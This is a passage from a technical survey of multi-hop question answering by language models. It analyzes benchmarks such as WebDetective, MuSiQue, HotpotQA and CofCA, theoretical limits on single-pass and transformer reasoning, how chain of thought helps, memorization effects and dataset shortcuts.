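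Even the 14% may be too high. For the combination failures, the researchers asked the model each sub-question separately, then repeated the whole question with the model's two answers in the prompt. Average F1 across the five languages rose from 7.2% to 39.8%. The model could have answered correctly by copying its second answer, because the last sub-question has the same answer as the whole question. The still-low score suggests that some of these answers were correct but worded differently from the key, or in the wrong language.

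Sub-question tests can also make a model seem to ignore a document it uses. Gemma failed the first sub-question but passed the second in 7% of the cases where it answered the full question correctly in English. When Meng and colleagues removed words from the first document, the probability of the right answer fell, so Gemma was using that document rather than taking a shortcut, even though it couldn't name the bridge entity.

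People seem to find combining facts easy. In *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) found that crowd workers combined facts correctly 97% of the time, although they answered only 84% of single-hop and 80% of multi-hop questions correctly.

### An early comparison of retrievers and readers

The dispute over whether retrievers or readers cause more errors also dates from this period. *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022) used science questions that require up to 12 short statements. Classifying Phobos as a moon, for example, requires the facts that Phobos orbits Mars, that Mars is a planet and that moons orbit planets.

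The largest Flan-T5 model tested, with 11 billion parameters, had an F1 of 51.8 when it had to reason over several retrieved statements. Its F1 was only 59.7 when it was given a single statement that contained the answer. Retrieval and combination together therefore lowered its F1 by about 8 points, but it fell about 40 points short of a perfect score even when there was nothing to combine. Strict scoring explains part of that shortfall, since 32% of a sample of 50 Flan-T5 answers based on the single statement were correct but had a low F1.

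In another test, the retriever missed at least one needed statement for nearly 85% of 340 questions. Flan-T5 answered 19% of those questions correctly, and 34% of those for which the retriever found every needed statement. BehnamGhader and colleagues concluded that the retriever was more to blame. By these figures, about 87% of the errors occurred when a statement was missing. But complete retrieval would have removed only 16% of all errors if it had raised accuracy on the questions with missing statements to 34%. The same data can therefore support blaming either the retriever or the language model, much as in the 2026 dispute.

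### Silent reasoning over remembered facts

Much of the work that followed Press and colleagues tests silent reasoning, in which a model must answer without writing any steps. In these tests, a model can seem to combine two facts when it has only learned to associate the question with the answer. When asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it may guess the United States because her name often appears near that country's name. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text.

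Other researchers teach models invented facts, which rules out such associations. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure for facts about 100,000 invented people. For people held out of the two-hop training, most models could separately name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but they could almost never give the birthday when asked for that of "X's friend".

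Models seem to fail between the two recalls. A model computes its answer through a sequence of layers, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that later layers often don't use a bridge entity the model has correctly retrieved. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a possible remedy on synthetic data. A standard model answered almost no two-hop questions correctly if the bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. They then built models that run through their layers twice and pass the bridge entity to the second run as if it were an input word. Two of three versions became almost perfect when trained to predict only the answer, but improved and then got worse when trained to predict every word, as language models normally are.

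Language models are slow to learn to combine facts through ordinary training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model correctly answered at least 99% of one-hop questions about birth years, but on two-hop questions only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

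Larger commercial models do considerably better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. For the two newer models, the question was followed by filler, a count from 1 to 300, which improved their scores. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its results are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning, so the experimenter had to suppress it indirectly and may have missed some hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has since done much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-hop questions answered without written reasoning.

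In the same work, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when answering from memory. A further test gave Opus 4.5 a prompt with a table of possible facts for each hop, and repeated the tables and the question. It then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions, still without writing any steps. This shows that a model can silently chain facts in a prompt even when it often can't do so from memory. It doesn't predict a perfect score on MuSiQue, because looking up exact matches in a table is easier than reading passages.

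### WebDetective

Search agents have to find facts before they can combine them, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which step failed. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the WebDetective benchmark to separate the two kinds of failure. Its 200 questions don't describe the path to the answer. To answer "Who is Kane Cornes's father?", for example, an agent has to discover that Kane has a brother, Chad, whose stepmother is married to Graham Cornes.

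The agent searches a modified copy of Wikipedia that hides each entity on the path until the agent has visited the page before it. During construction, a language model was tested on each question to confirm that it failed from memory, succeeded with the full evidence, and failed when any piece was removed. Two people then reviewed about 450 questions and kept 200. Some inferences are still uncertain. For example, brothers can have different fathers.

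Song and colleagues count an agent's knowledge as sufficient if it visited the page for every fact or could supply the missing facts from memory when asked about them one by one. Knowledge also counts as sufficient if the agent took a different path and a judge model can answer from the pages it visited. The researchers score the answers separately, with one F1 score that rewards correct answers when knowledge is sufficient and another that rewards refusals when it is not. The generation score is the average of the two, multiplied by the share of questions with sufficient knowledge.

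The best of the 25 models, OpenAI's o3-Pro, answered 56% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 79% of the questions, but its generation score was only 23.2%. Song and colleagues conclude that synthesis, not search, is the main bottleneck. However, the two GPT-5 figures are not directly comparable. If GPT-5 had correctly answered every question for which it had sufficient knowledge but refused none of the others, its generation score would still have been only about 35%.

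The number of questions behind each score gives a clearer picture. The published percentages are precise enough to recover these counts.

| Model | All questions correct (%) | Sufficient knowledge | Right | Refused | Wrong | Failures that became right with clean evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0 | 142 | 83 | 3 | 56 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 158 | 88 | 1 | 69 | 52 |
| Grok 4 | 50.5 | 148 | 84 | 30 | 34 | 41 |
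| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 21.5 | 145 | 41 | 4 | 100 | 28 |
| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 13.5 | 109 | 18 | 66 | 25 | 23 |

The "Right", "Refused" and "Wrong" columns cover only questions for which the model had sufficient knowledge. GPT-5 answered 56% of these correctly, so the real gap between its searching and its answering is large, but much smaller than the difference between 79% and 23%. Refusals account for almost none of GPT-5's failures, nearly half of Grok 4's and most of Doubao's. A model can therefore score low on using knowledge because it is too cautious or because it answers wrongly.

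Most of GPT-5's wrong answers don't seem to be combination failures either. The last column comes from a test in which the researchers gave each model only the relevant evidence from the pages it had visited. GPT-5 then answered 52 of its 70 failed questions correctly, which suggests that it could combine the facts but had lost track of them in a long and cluttered search. Chance may explain some of these recoveries, because GPT-5 also failed in this test on ten questions it had answered correctly during its search.

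Qwen3 recovered only 28 of its 104 failures, so clutter explains a much smaller share of them. But the clean evidence omits any fact that the model never found and could recall only when asked directly. Some of the remaining failures are therefore more like the memory failures that Press and colleagues measured than errors made with every fact in view.

Keeping better track of the evidence helps somewhat. Song and colleagues built an agent that stores each finding with a reference to its source and checks every proposed answer against those sources. With a later version of DeepSeek R1, it answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, up from 20.5%. The agent also ran several searches in parallel and found enough information more often, so combining facts better accounts for only part of the gain.

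### How errors multiply along a chain

Even a reliable model will often fail on long chains if each step carries its own risk of error. The formula behind MuSiQue's design treats the steps as independent, so a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes a chain of *k* steps with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that is 95% reliable per step would complete about 90% of two-step chains and 81% of four-step chains. To complete 95% of four-step chains, it would need to get each step right about 98.7% of the time.

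Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model still averages 95% per step, but all its errors fall on the same 5% of questions, perhaps because they concern an obscure subject. It then completes 95% of four-step chains correctly. If no two errors fall on the same question, it completes only 80% correctly. The 81% estimate, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case, and the true figure is higher if errors tend to cluster.

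A model can also correct its own errors. If it repairs half of them before they affect the next step, its reliability rises from 95% to 97.5% per step, and it completes about 90% of four-step chains correctly. A model can make these repairs when it writes out its reasoning, but not when it answers directly, because then it has no draft to check.

The formula also holds only if a wrong step always leads to a wrong answer. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the model given passages answered 58.7% of first sub-questions and 65.1% of second ones correctly. Multiplying these rates gives 38% for the joined questions, but the model answered 60.3% of them correctly. When it got only the second sub-question right, it still answered the joined question correctly 75% of the time, so it often didn't need the correct answer to the first.

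Meng and colleagues removed questions with that kind of shortcut, and model scores still fell more slowly than the formula predicts. Gemma's F1 was 56.1 on two-hop questions, 48.8 on three-hop and 40.5 on four-hop. If we treat F1 as a success rate, the two-hop score implies about 75% per step, which would give 42% for three hops and 31% for four. This comparison is rough because questions with different numbers of hops also differ in other ways.

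Longer chains can also make each step harder, and accuracy then falls faster than the formula predicts. In the annotations by Yadav and colleagues, a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters reasoned fully correctly on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. The formula would give 39% for three hops and 28% for four. The four-hop result appears to be based on one success in eleven, but the three-hop result is also below the formula's prediction.

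## Theoretical limits on answering in one pass

Some researchers argue that a model must make errors on long chains if it answers in a single pass. "Single pass" has two meanings. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for one call to a model, which may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. In the theory of computation, it usually means one forward pass, the calculation that produces one token. A limit on one forward pass restricts direct answering, but a chain of thought can lift it, because the model runs another forward pass for every token it writes.

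### The Fano-style bound

Wan and colleagues measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Sixteen equally likely answers have an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits, and an answer that is already certain has an entropy of 0. Their argument uses these quantities:

- *A* is the correct answer, one of *N* possible answers.
- *Q* is the question, and *D* is the supplied text.
- *Y* is everything the model writes, including its reasoning and its final answer.
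- *P*<sub>e</sub> is the probability that the final answer is wrong.
- β = H(*A* | *Q*, *D*) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the question and the text. The researchers call it the information demand.
- *C* = H(*Y*) is the entropy of the output, which they call the model's capacity.

The derivation starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

H(*A* | *Q*, *D*, *Y*) ≤ h(*P*<sub>e</sub>) + *P*<sub>e</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1).

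The left side is the uncertainty that remains after someone has also read the model's output. To remove it, an informant could first reveal whether the model is right. That takes at most h(*P*<sub>e</sub>) bits on average, where h(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) is at most 1. If the model is wrong, the informant must also identify the correct answer among the other *N* − 1, which takes at most log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1) bits.

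The output cannot remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, so β − H(*A* | *Q*, *D*, *Y*) ≤ *C*. Combining the two inequalities gives the theorem:

h(*P*<sub>e</sub>) + *P*<sub>e</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1) ≥ β − *C*.

If all *N* answers are equally likely given the question and the text, β is log<sub>2</sub> *N*. Replacing h(*P*<sub>e</sub>) with 1 and log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1) with β can only make the left side larger, so 1 + *P*<sub>e</sub>β ≥ β − *C*. Accuracy is 1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>, and therefore

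accuracy ≤ (*C* + 1)/β.

With 16 equally likely answers, β is 4 bits, and an output that carries 1 bit can have an accuracy of at most (1 + 1)/4, or 50%. This bound is loose, since an output with only two possible values can match at most two of the 16 answers, which limits its accuracy to 12.5%.

In Wan and colleagues' formula, the cap on accuracy declines gradually once β exceeds *C* + 1, although they describe an "accuracy cliff" there. A demand 10% above that point lowers the cap only to 91%.

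### When the evidence settles the answer

Multi-hop benchmarks are designed to supply text that settles the answer. If the text does settle it, no uncertainty about the answer remains given *Q* and *D*, so β is 0. The theorem then requires only that its left side be at least −*C*, which is true at any accuracy, including 100%.

Wan and colleagues instead assume that the possible answers are nearly equally likely, which they argue is the case when a text is full of similar names, dates or organisations. But β, as they define it, measures how much uncertainty about the answer remains given the text, not how hard the text is to read. A prompt may mention 16 counties, but if it also states that Lloyd Dane was born in Eldon and that Eldon is in Miller County, only Miller County is correct.

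Capacity also doesn't matter when the text leaves the answer open. Suppose the passages fit two counties equally well. In the theorem's setting, the model uses only the question and the text, so its output can't contain any further information about which county is right. The output then removes no uncertainty, and the theorem becomes h(*P*<sub>e</sub>) + *P*<sub>e</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1) ≥ β. This still limits accuracy, but *C* no longer appears in it. Writing more wouldn't overcome the limit, and neither would dividing the work among several calls.

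The paper also defines capacity inconsistently. The main text defines it as H(*Y*), but the appendix defines it as H(*Y* | *Q*, *D*), the uncertainty about what the model will write in response to a given prompt. By the appendix's definition, a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt has zero capacity, even if that response is a long and correct chain of reasoning.

One could also define β as difficulty, meaning the uncertainty left for a reader with limited time or ability. This fits the real problem the researchers describe, in which relevant facts become lost among distractors. But the proof doesn't hold with this definition, because a short output can remove far more uncertainty for a limited reader than its own entropy. Suppose a reader has time for only one of two passages, and one of them gives the date of birth that the question asks for. A one-bit hint about which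 passage to read can let the reader answer with certainty instead of guessing among thousands of dates. The name of a bridge entity may help a language model similarly. A theorem about limited readers would need to start from assumptions about what they can compute.

### Accuracy by number of hops and length of text

The experiment is informative even if the theorem doesn't apply to it. A program built chains of up to four facts from templates such as "Person A wrote Book B". It surrounded them with sentences from the same templates about other people and things, and added irrelevant text to reach the desired length. It also put the facts out of order, so that the second fact in a chain came before the first. The benchmark has 300 questions for each number of hops, from one to four, at each of six lengths, or 7,200 in total.

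| Hops | Length (tokens) | Qwen3-14B, direct answering (F1) | Chain of thought (F1) | InfoQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

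(InfoQA is the researchers' own system, which divides a question among several calls.)

With 500 tokens of text, Qwen3-14B scored 0.26 on four-hop questions when it answered directly and 0.98 with a chain of thought. It could find and combine all four facts, but usually only if it wrote out the steps. GPT-4o also did better with a chain of thought when given the gold chemistry passages, though its gain was smaller. With 10,000 tokens and a chain of thought, Qwen3-14B scored only 0.09 on four-hop questions but 0.96 on questions that needed a single fact.

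The number of hops may not be the only cause of this decline. For a given length, the program generates 2.8 times as many similar distractors for a four-hop question as for a one-hop question, so longer chains also come with more confusing text. Wan and colleagues report in their appendix that removing distractors almost eliminated the effect of extra hops, but the result they seem to rely on comes from a version of InfoQA without question decomposition, not from a test without distractors.

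Some distractors could also make a question ambiguous. One published distractor for the statement that Frank Herbert wrote *Dune* is that he wrote *Dune Messiah*. A question about the film adapted from Herbert's book could then refer to either book. The high one-hop scores suggest that such conflicts are rare for the first fact in a chain, but the researchers report no separate test of the later facts.

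Other models and tests don't show such an early decline. GPT-5 stayed nearly perfect on synthetic two-hop questions in far longer texts, although the distractors in those texts were much less similar to the facts. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on NeoQA, distractors didn't hurt its performance.

### Why a close fit does not confirm the theorem

To compare these scores with the theorem, Wan and colleagues need a value of β for each combination of hops and length. They don't measure it, but assume that

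β = β<sub>0</sub> + α*L*γ<sup>*h* − 1</sup>,

where *h* is the number of hops, *L* is the length in tokens, β<sub>0</sub> is a fixed cost, α is the cost of each token of text and γ is the growth with each hop. For every prompting method separately, they then choose the values of β<sub>0</sub>, α, γ and *C* that bring the predicted cap closest to the 24 average scores.

The curves fit well, with an average error of 0.03 for chain of thought and 0.10 for direct answering. But the theorem doesn't imply this formula for β. The fit shows that scores fall fairly regularly as texts and chains get longer, and many other falling curves with four adjustable numbers would probably fit as well.

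The fitted numbers also can't be measurements in bits, because doubling *C* + 1, β<sub>0</sub> and α together leaves the curve unchanged. For the same reason, comparisons of capacity between methods are unreliable. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over five chains of thought, scores slightly higher than a single chain of thought but has a lower fitted capacity (99 compared with 131). Its α is also smaller, and the two curves are almost identical.

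The fitted demand for directly answering a four-hop question with 10,000 tokens of text is 2,740 bits. Even if a different candidate answer began at every token, choosing among them would take only about 13 bits.

Some observed scores also exceed the fitted caps, which would be impossible if the caps were true upper limits. With 10,000 tokens, chain of thought scored 0.76 on two-hop questions, above its fitted cap of 0.64. With 4,000 tokens, it scored 0.49 on four-hop questions, above the cap of 0.37. Scores can fall on either side of the curves because the fitting procedure minimises the distance in both directions, so the curves describe the average trend.

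### InfoQA

InfoQA answers one hop per call and repeats three steps until it reaches the final answer:

1. The model picks out a single-hop question that it can answer from the text. For the question about Lloyd Dane's county, this would be "Where was Lloyd Dane born?"
2. It puts the result into the original question, which becomes "Which county does Eldon belong to?"
3. It discards its reasoning, so the next call receives only the rewritten question and the text.

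Over two to four hops, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.86 with InfoQA, 0.73 with a chain of thought and 0.75 with self-consistency. The smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 0.74, 0.65 and 0.66.

When InfoQA kept its earlier reasoning in the prompt, Qwen3-14B's average fell from 0.86 to 0.78, so discarding old reasoning accounts for more than half of the system's lead over chain of thought. Removing decomposition lowered the average to 0.65, but this test probably exaggerates the value of splitting the question. The same change lowered the average on one-hop questions, which have nothing to split, from 0.99 to 0.61, so the prompt that replaced decomposition evidently did harm of its own.

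Wan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to "semantic drift", in which the rewritten question loses a condition, such as a date, and the model follows a plausible but wrong chain. In very long texts, the model can also fail to answer a single-hop question, and these failures add up over several hops.

InfoQA also does more computation than a single chain of thought, because every call rereads the text and can write up to 4,096 tokens. Self-consistency makes five calls but gains very little from them, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain InfoQA's lead.

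Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use information theory to argue against dividing the work among several model calls. If one call reads the text and passes notes to another, the notes can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. A perfect reader with the whole text would therefore do at least as well as one with only the notes. They compared a single call with a series of calls, giving each approach the same budget of reasoning tokens. On four-hop MuSiQue questions with a budget of 500 tokens, the single call scored 2 to 5 points higher for three models and tied for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FRAMES, another multi-hop benchmark, the series of calls did better with both Gemini models. Tran and Kiela caution that Gemini's controls on reasoning length can inflate such gains. They also describe both benchmarks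 as tests of world knowledge, so the results may not carry over to reading supplied passages.

Tran and Kiela's argument doesn't rule out InfoQA's gains, because real models read long texts imperfectly. They predict that dividing the work can help in that case. Among the argument's conditions, *PACE* (2026) lists an equal token budget and reasoning that doesn't get worse over long contexts. InfoQA's advantage over chain of thought did appear mainly in longer texts, where a single call had begun to fail.

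### Composing two functions in one layer

Both information-theoretic arguments leave out the work of extracting an answer from the text, which theorems about computation address directly. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a prompt through a fixed sequence of layers. In each layer, attention passes a limited amount of information to each token from other tokens.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, asked whether one transformer layer can join two facts. In their example, the prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on April 15, 1771. The question is when Frédéric's father was born. To answer, the model has to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* gives a person's father and *f* gives a person's birthday. The prompt lists *n* values of each function.

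The proof involves three people. Grace knows every value of *g*, Faye knows every value of *f*, and Xavier must work out *f*(*g*(*x*)), the birthday of *x*'s father, from one message from each of them. Grace can send *g*(*x*), the father's name. Faye doesn't know that name, so she can't tell which birthday Xavier needs and has to send them all. If there are *n* birthdays and each has *n* possible values, her message takes *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits.

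A single attention layer has the same problem. The token that produces the answer collects information about birthdays and fathers at the same time, before the relevant father has been identified. The layer has *H* parallel parts, called heads, and each collects *d* numbers and a total, with *p* bits per number. The token therefore receives at most *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits about *f*. If *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* is larger than that, the layer must get some questions wrong.

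For a layer with 40 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit is 82,560 bits. The theorem then applies only if the prompt lists more than about 6,500 values of each function. With 10,000 values, it guarantees an error rate of at least 13% on random lists. A prompt with 20 passages lists far fewer values, and current models have dozens of layers rather than one.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem requires long lists and doesn't carry over to models with several layers, though they suspect that deeper models share the weakness. They also give examples of models failing with much shorter lists, but the theorem doesn't explain those failures. They point out that the same reasoning applies to a single lookup, such as where Einstein was born, if the model has to produce the answer at the last token of the prompt, so the limit isn't specific to multi-hop questions.

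The same paper gives a limit for any fixed number of layers, assuming an unproven but widely accepted conjecture about computer memory. The limit covers tasks such as following links through a network of any size. The researchers say it matters only when the number of steps exceeds the logarithm of the prompt's length. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, that threshold is roughly 11 steps, so questions with two to four hops fall below it.

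### How many layers a chain needs

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit for models with several layers without relying on a conjecture. A model with *L* layers can't compose a sequence of *L* functions if *Hdp* ≤ *n*<sup>2<sup>−4*L*</sup></sup>, where *n* is now the length of the prompt. With one more layer, even a very small model can compose the sequence.

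The theorem's condition is far from being met in practice. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so with 40 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the theorem would apply only to prompts of more than 10<sup>1,000</sup> tokens.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses strings of letters to show that a model can also follow a chain with fewer layers than hops. Each hop goes from the current letter to its previous occurrence, then to the letter after that occurrence, where the next hop starts. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop starts at the final "a" and leads to "b", because the previous "a" is followed by "b". The second hop starts at that "b" and leads to "c", because the previous "b" is followed by "c".

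A transformer can do this for *k* hops with ⌊log<sub>2</sub> *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Two or three hops take three layers, and four hops take four. The number of layers grows slowly because the model can work on the whole string at once. Once every position has a link to the position one hop away, each can copy the link it finds there and so reach two hops ahead. Repeating this step extends the reach to four hops, then eight.

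Sanford and colleagues trained small models on strings of 100 letters. Each added layer roughly doubled the longest chain a model could learn, from four hops with four layers to 16 with six. They also argue that a model of limited width can't follow such chains with substantially fewer layers. The argument depends on a conjecture about parallel computing and applies to chains that grow with the length of the prompt, so it doesn't set a minimum number of layers for a four-hop question.

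Depth alone therefore shouldn't stop a current model from following two to four hops without writing out the steps when the facts are in its prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 did this when its prompt listed the facts in tables.

### What written steps add

Each token that a model writes becomes part of the input to its next forward pass, so writing out its reasoning lets a model with a fixed number of layers perform more serial steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a model of fixed depth that writes *T* intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* logic gates can. Without intermediate tokens, it can solve only problems that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps. In their experiments, shallow models learned tasks such as composing a series of permutations only when they used a chain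 of thought.

The power a model gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on how many it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the prompt's length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds much more on serial problems. Models can also gain serial steps without writing by running through the same layers repeatedly, as *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes.

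Chen and colleagues show that even a one-layer model can compose *L* functions if it writes *L* steps, so short chains need very few written steps. But the general theorems about chain of thought describe what happens as prompts grow without limit while the model's depth stays fixed. They don't predict how accurately a particular model will answer a four-hop question in 500 tokens of text.

These theoretical limits also can't explain why writing out steps raised Qwen3-14B's score on questions that need four lookups from 0.26 to 0.98. In theory, the model has enough layers to do four lookups in one pass, without writing anything. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written steps help only on inherently serial problems, but this result suggests that they can also help a great deal with short chains that a model could in principle follow without them.

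Training is a more likely explanation. A proof that a transformer can perform a task shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to answer two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions in a single forward pass. The models succeeded, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. Presenting the data in a planned order reduced this requirement but did not remove it. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, faster than in the letter-string task, so the required depth evidently depends on the task. A model like Qwen3-14B may therefore have enough layers to follow four hops in one pass but too little training in doing so.

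## Remembered answers, shortcuts and faulty answer keys

A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without reasoning over the gold passages, or reason over them correctly and still be marked wrong. Remembered facts and shortcuts usually raise a gold-evidence score above what the model can do with the text alone, while faulty questions, wrong answer keys and strict scoring lower it. Because these effects partly cancel, two models with the same score may differ greatly in how well they read.

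### Answers from memory

Most multi-hop benchmarks take their facts from Wikipedia, which is part of the training data of nearly every language model. A model that has memorized where Lloyd Dane was born can name the county without either gold passage. Memorized facts can also cause errors. If someone edited the second passage to place Eldon in Camden County, a model that relied on memory and still answered "Miller County" would be wrong according to the text. The same conflict arises in ordinary use when a document is newer than the model's training data.

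In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from answering from memory by changing the facts. They had GPT-4 replace the names and key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the text into Chinese and back to change the wording. GPT-4 wrote one two-hop, one three-hop and one four-hop question for each new passage, and people checked the questions. GPT-4 matched the answer key on 69.9% of 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions, but on only 53.1% of the two-hop questions about edited passages.

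Memory may account for only part of that 16.8-point difference, because the two sets contain different questions. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions, and GPT-4 wrote the new ones. GPT-4 also reviewed 100 of the new two-hop questions and found six whose answers didn't follow from the passage.

*CofCA* makes a closer comparison in a smaller experiment, which edited another 300 HotpotQA passages and tested the models after each stage. GPT-4 scored 71.4% with the original passages, 65.6% after the names changed and 63.5% after the rewording. Rewording changes no facts, but the score still fell by about two points, so clumsier or less familiar text may explain some of the total 7.9-point drop. The rest combines both effects of memory. A model can no longer use remembered answers that were right before the edit, and it may also give an old answer despite the new text. Counting the wrong answers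 that match the unedited passage would separate the two effects, but the published scores show only the combined drop.

Invented names remove the help a model gets from memory without creating a conflict between its memory and the passage. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, rewrote MuSiQue questions around people and things that don't exist. In their example, Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript "River Notes" becomes "Winter Letters", and the North Museum becomes the Harbor Museum. They inserted the new facts into the original passages and left the rest unchanged.

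| Model | Questions | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 71.4 | 63.5 | −7.9 |
| o1-preview | HotpotQA | 78.4 | 68.2 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | MuSiQue | 71.2 | 68.5 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | MuSiQue | 84.9 | 72.6 | −12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | MuSiQue | 97.3 | 94.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | MuSiQue | 93.2 | 94.5 | +1.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | MuSiQue | 94.3 | 90.0 | −4.3 |

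(The HotpotQA rows come from *CofCA* and use exact match. The MuSiQue rows come from *REALHOP*, which uses a model judge.)

The last three models are from 2026, and their average score fell only from 94.9% to 93.0%. The average for six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell from 65.5% to 58.8%. Each of the test's 73 questions is worth about 1.4 points, so the newer models lost only one or two questions each on average. Even that small loss may not come from memory, because the rewriting also split some facts into two statements that the reader has to combine. Memory therefore seems to add very little to these newer models' MuSiQue scores, although it may have added considerably more to DeepSeek R1's.

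### Questions that one passage can answer

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that the Lomako reserve protects. The first gold passage identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the second gives its former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten supplied passages describes an animal, so a reader can copy the former name from it without using the passage about the reserve.

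Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that cannot combine information from two passages. It reads the question with one passage at a time, proposes an answer from each, and scores how likely each passage is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the passage with the lowest such score. Its F1 on HotpotQA with distractors was 67.1, less than three points below the best system on the public leaderboard. When the researchers cut each question to five words, starting with the question word, its F1 was still 52.1.

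The researchers then had graduate students answer 200 bridge questions with all ten passages, and the students scored an F1 of 87.4. A different group still scored 82.1 on the same questions without the gold passage that leads to the bridge entity.

Min and colleagues also examined 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both hops. In 35, as in the bonobo question, the distractors were too weak to compete with the answer. Another 26 contained a condition that the reader could ignore. For example, one question describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so the description isn't needed to identify him. Eight asked for a single fact, and four had wrong or ambiguous answer keys. Comparison questions were harder to answer with a shortcut. On those that required both facts, the single-passage model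 did little better than chance.

Harder distractors only partly prevented the model from answering without combining information from different passages. When the researchers chose the distractors that misled the model most, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After training on similar distractors, the model recovered to 60.1, still using no combined information.

A year later, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test that measures how much of any model's score could come from shortcuts. Suppose a question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One gold fact gives the year as 1947, and the other states that India became independent in 1947. The test has three steps:

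1. The model answers with the first gold fact missing.
2. It answers again with the first fact restored and the second missing.
3. The researchers keep whichever answer the model was more confident in.

If that answer is right, the model didn't need to connect the facts, because it never had both at once. Here it might pick India only because no other passage mentions a country becoming independent. When a question has more than two gold facts, the researchers try every way of dividing them into two groups, and a single success counts as a shortcut.

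XLNet, a large language model for its time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. By this test, only 17.5 of those points required connecting facts. A much simpler neural network got about as many points that required connecting facts, so most of XLNet's improvement over it came on questions that the models could answer by shortcuts. The test shows what a model could do with partial evidence, but it doesn't prove that XLNet took a shortcut when it had both facts.

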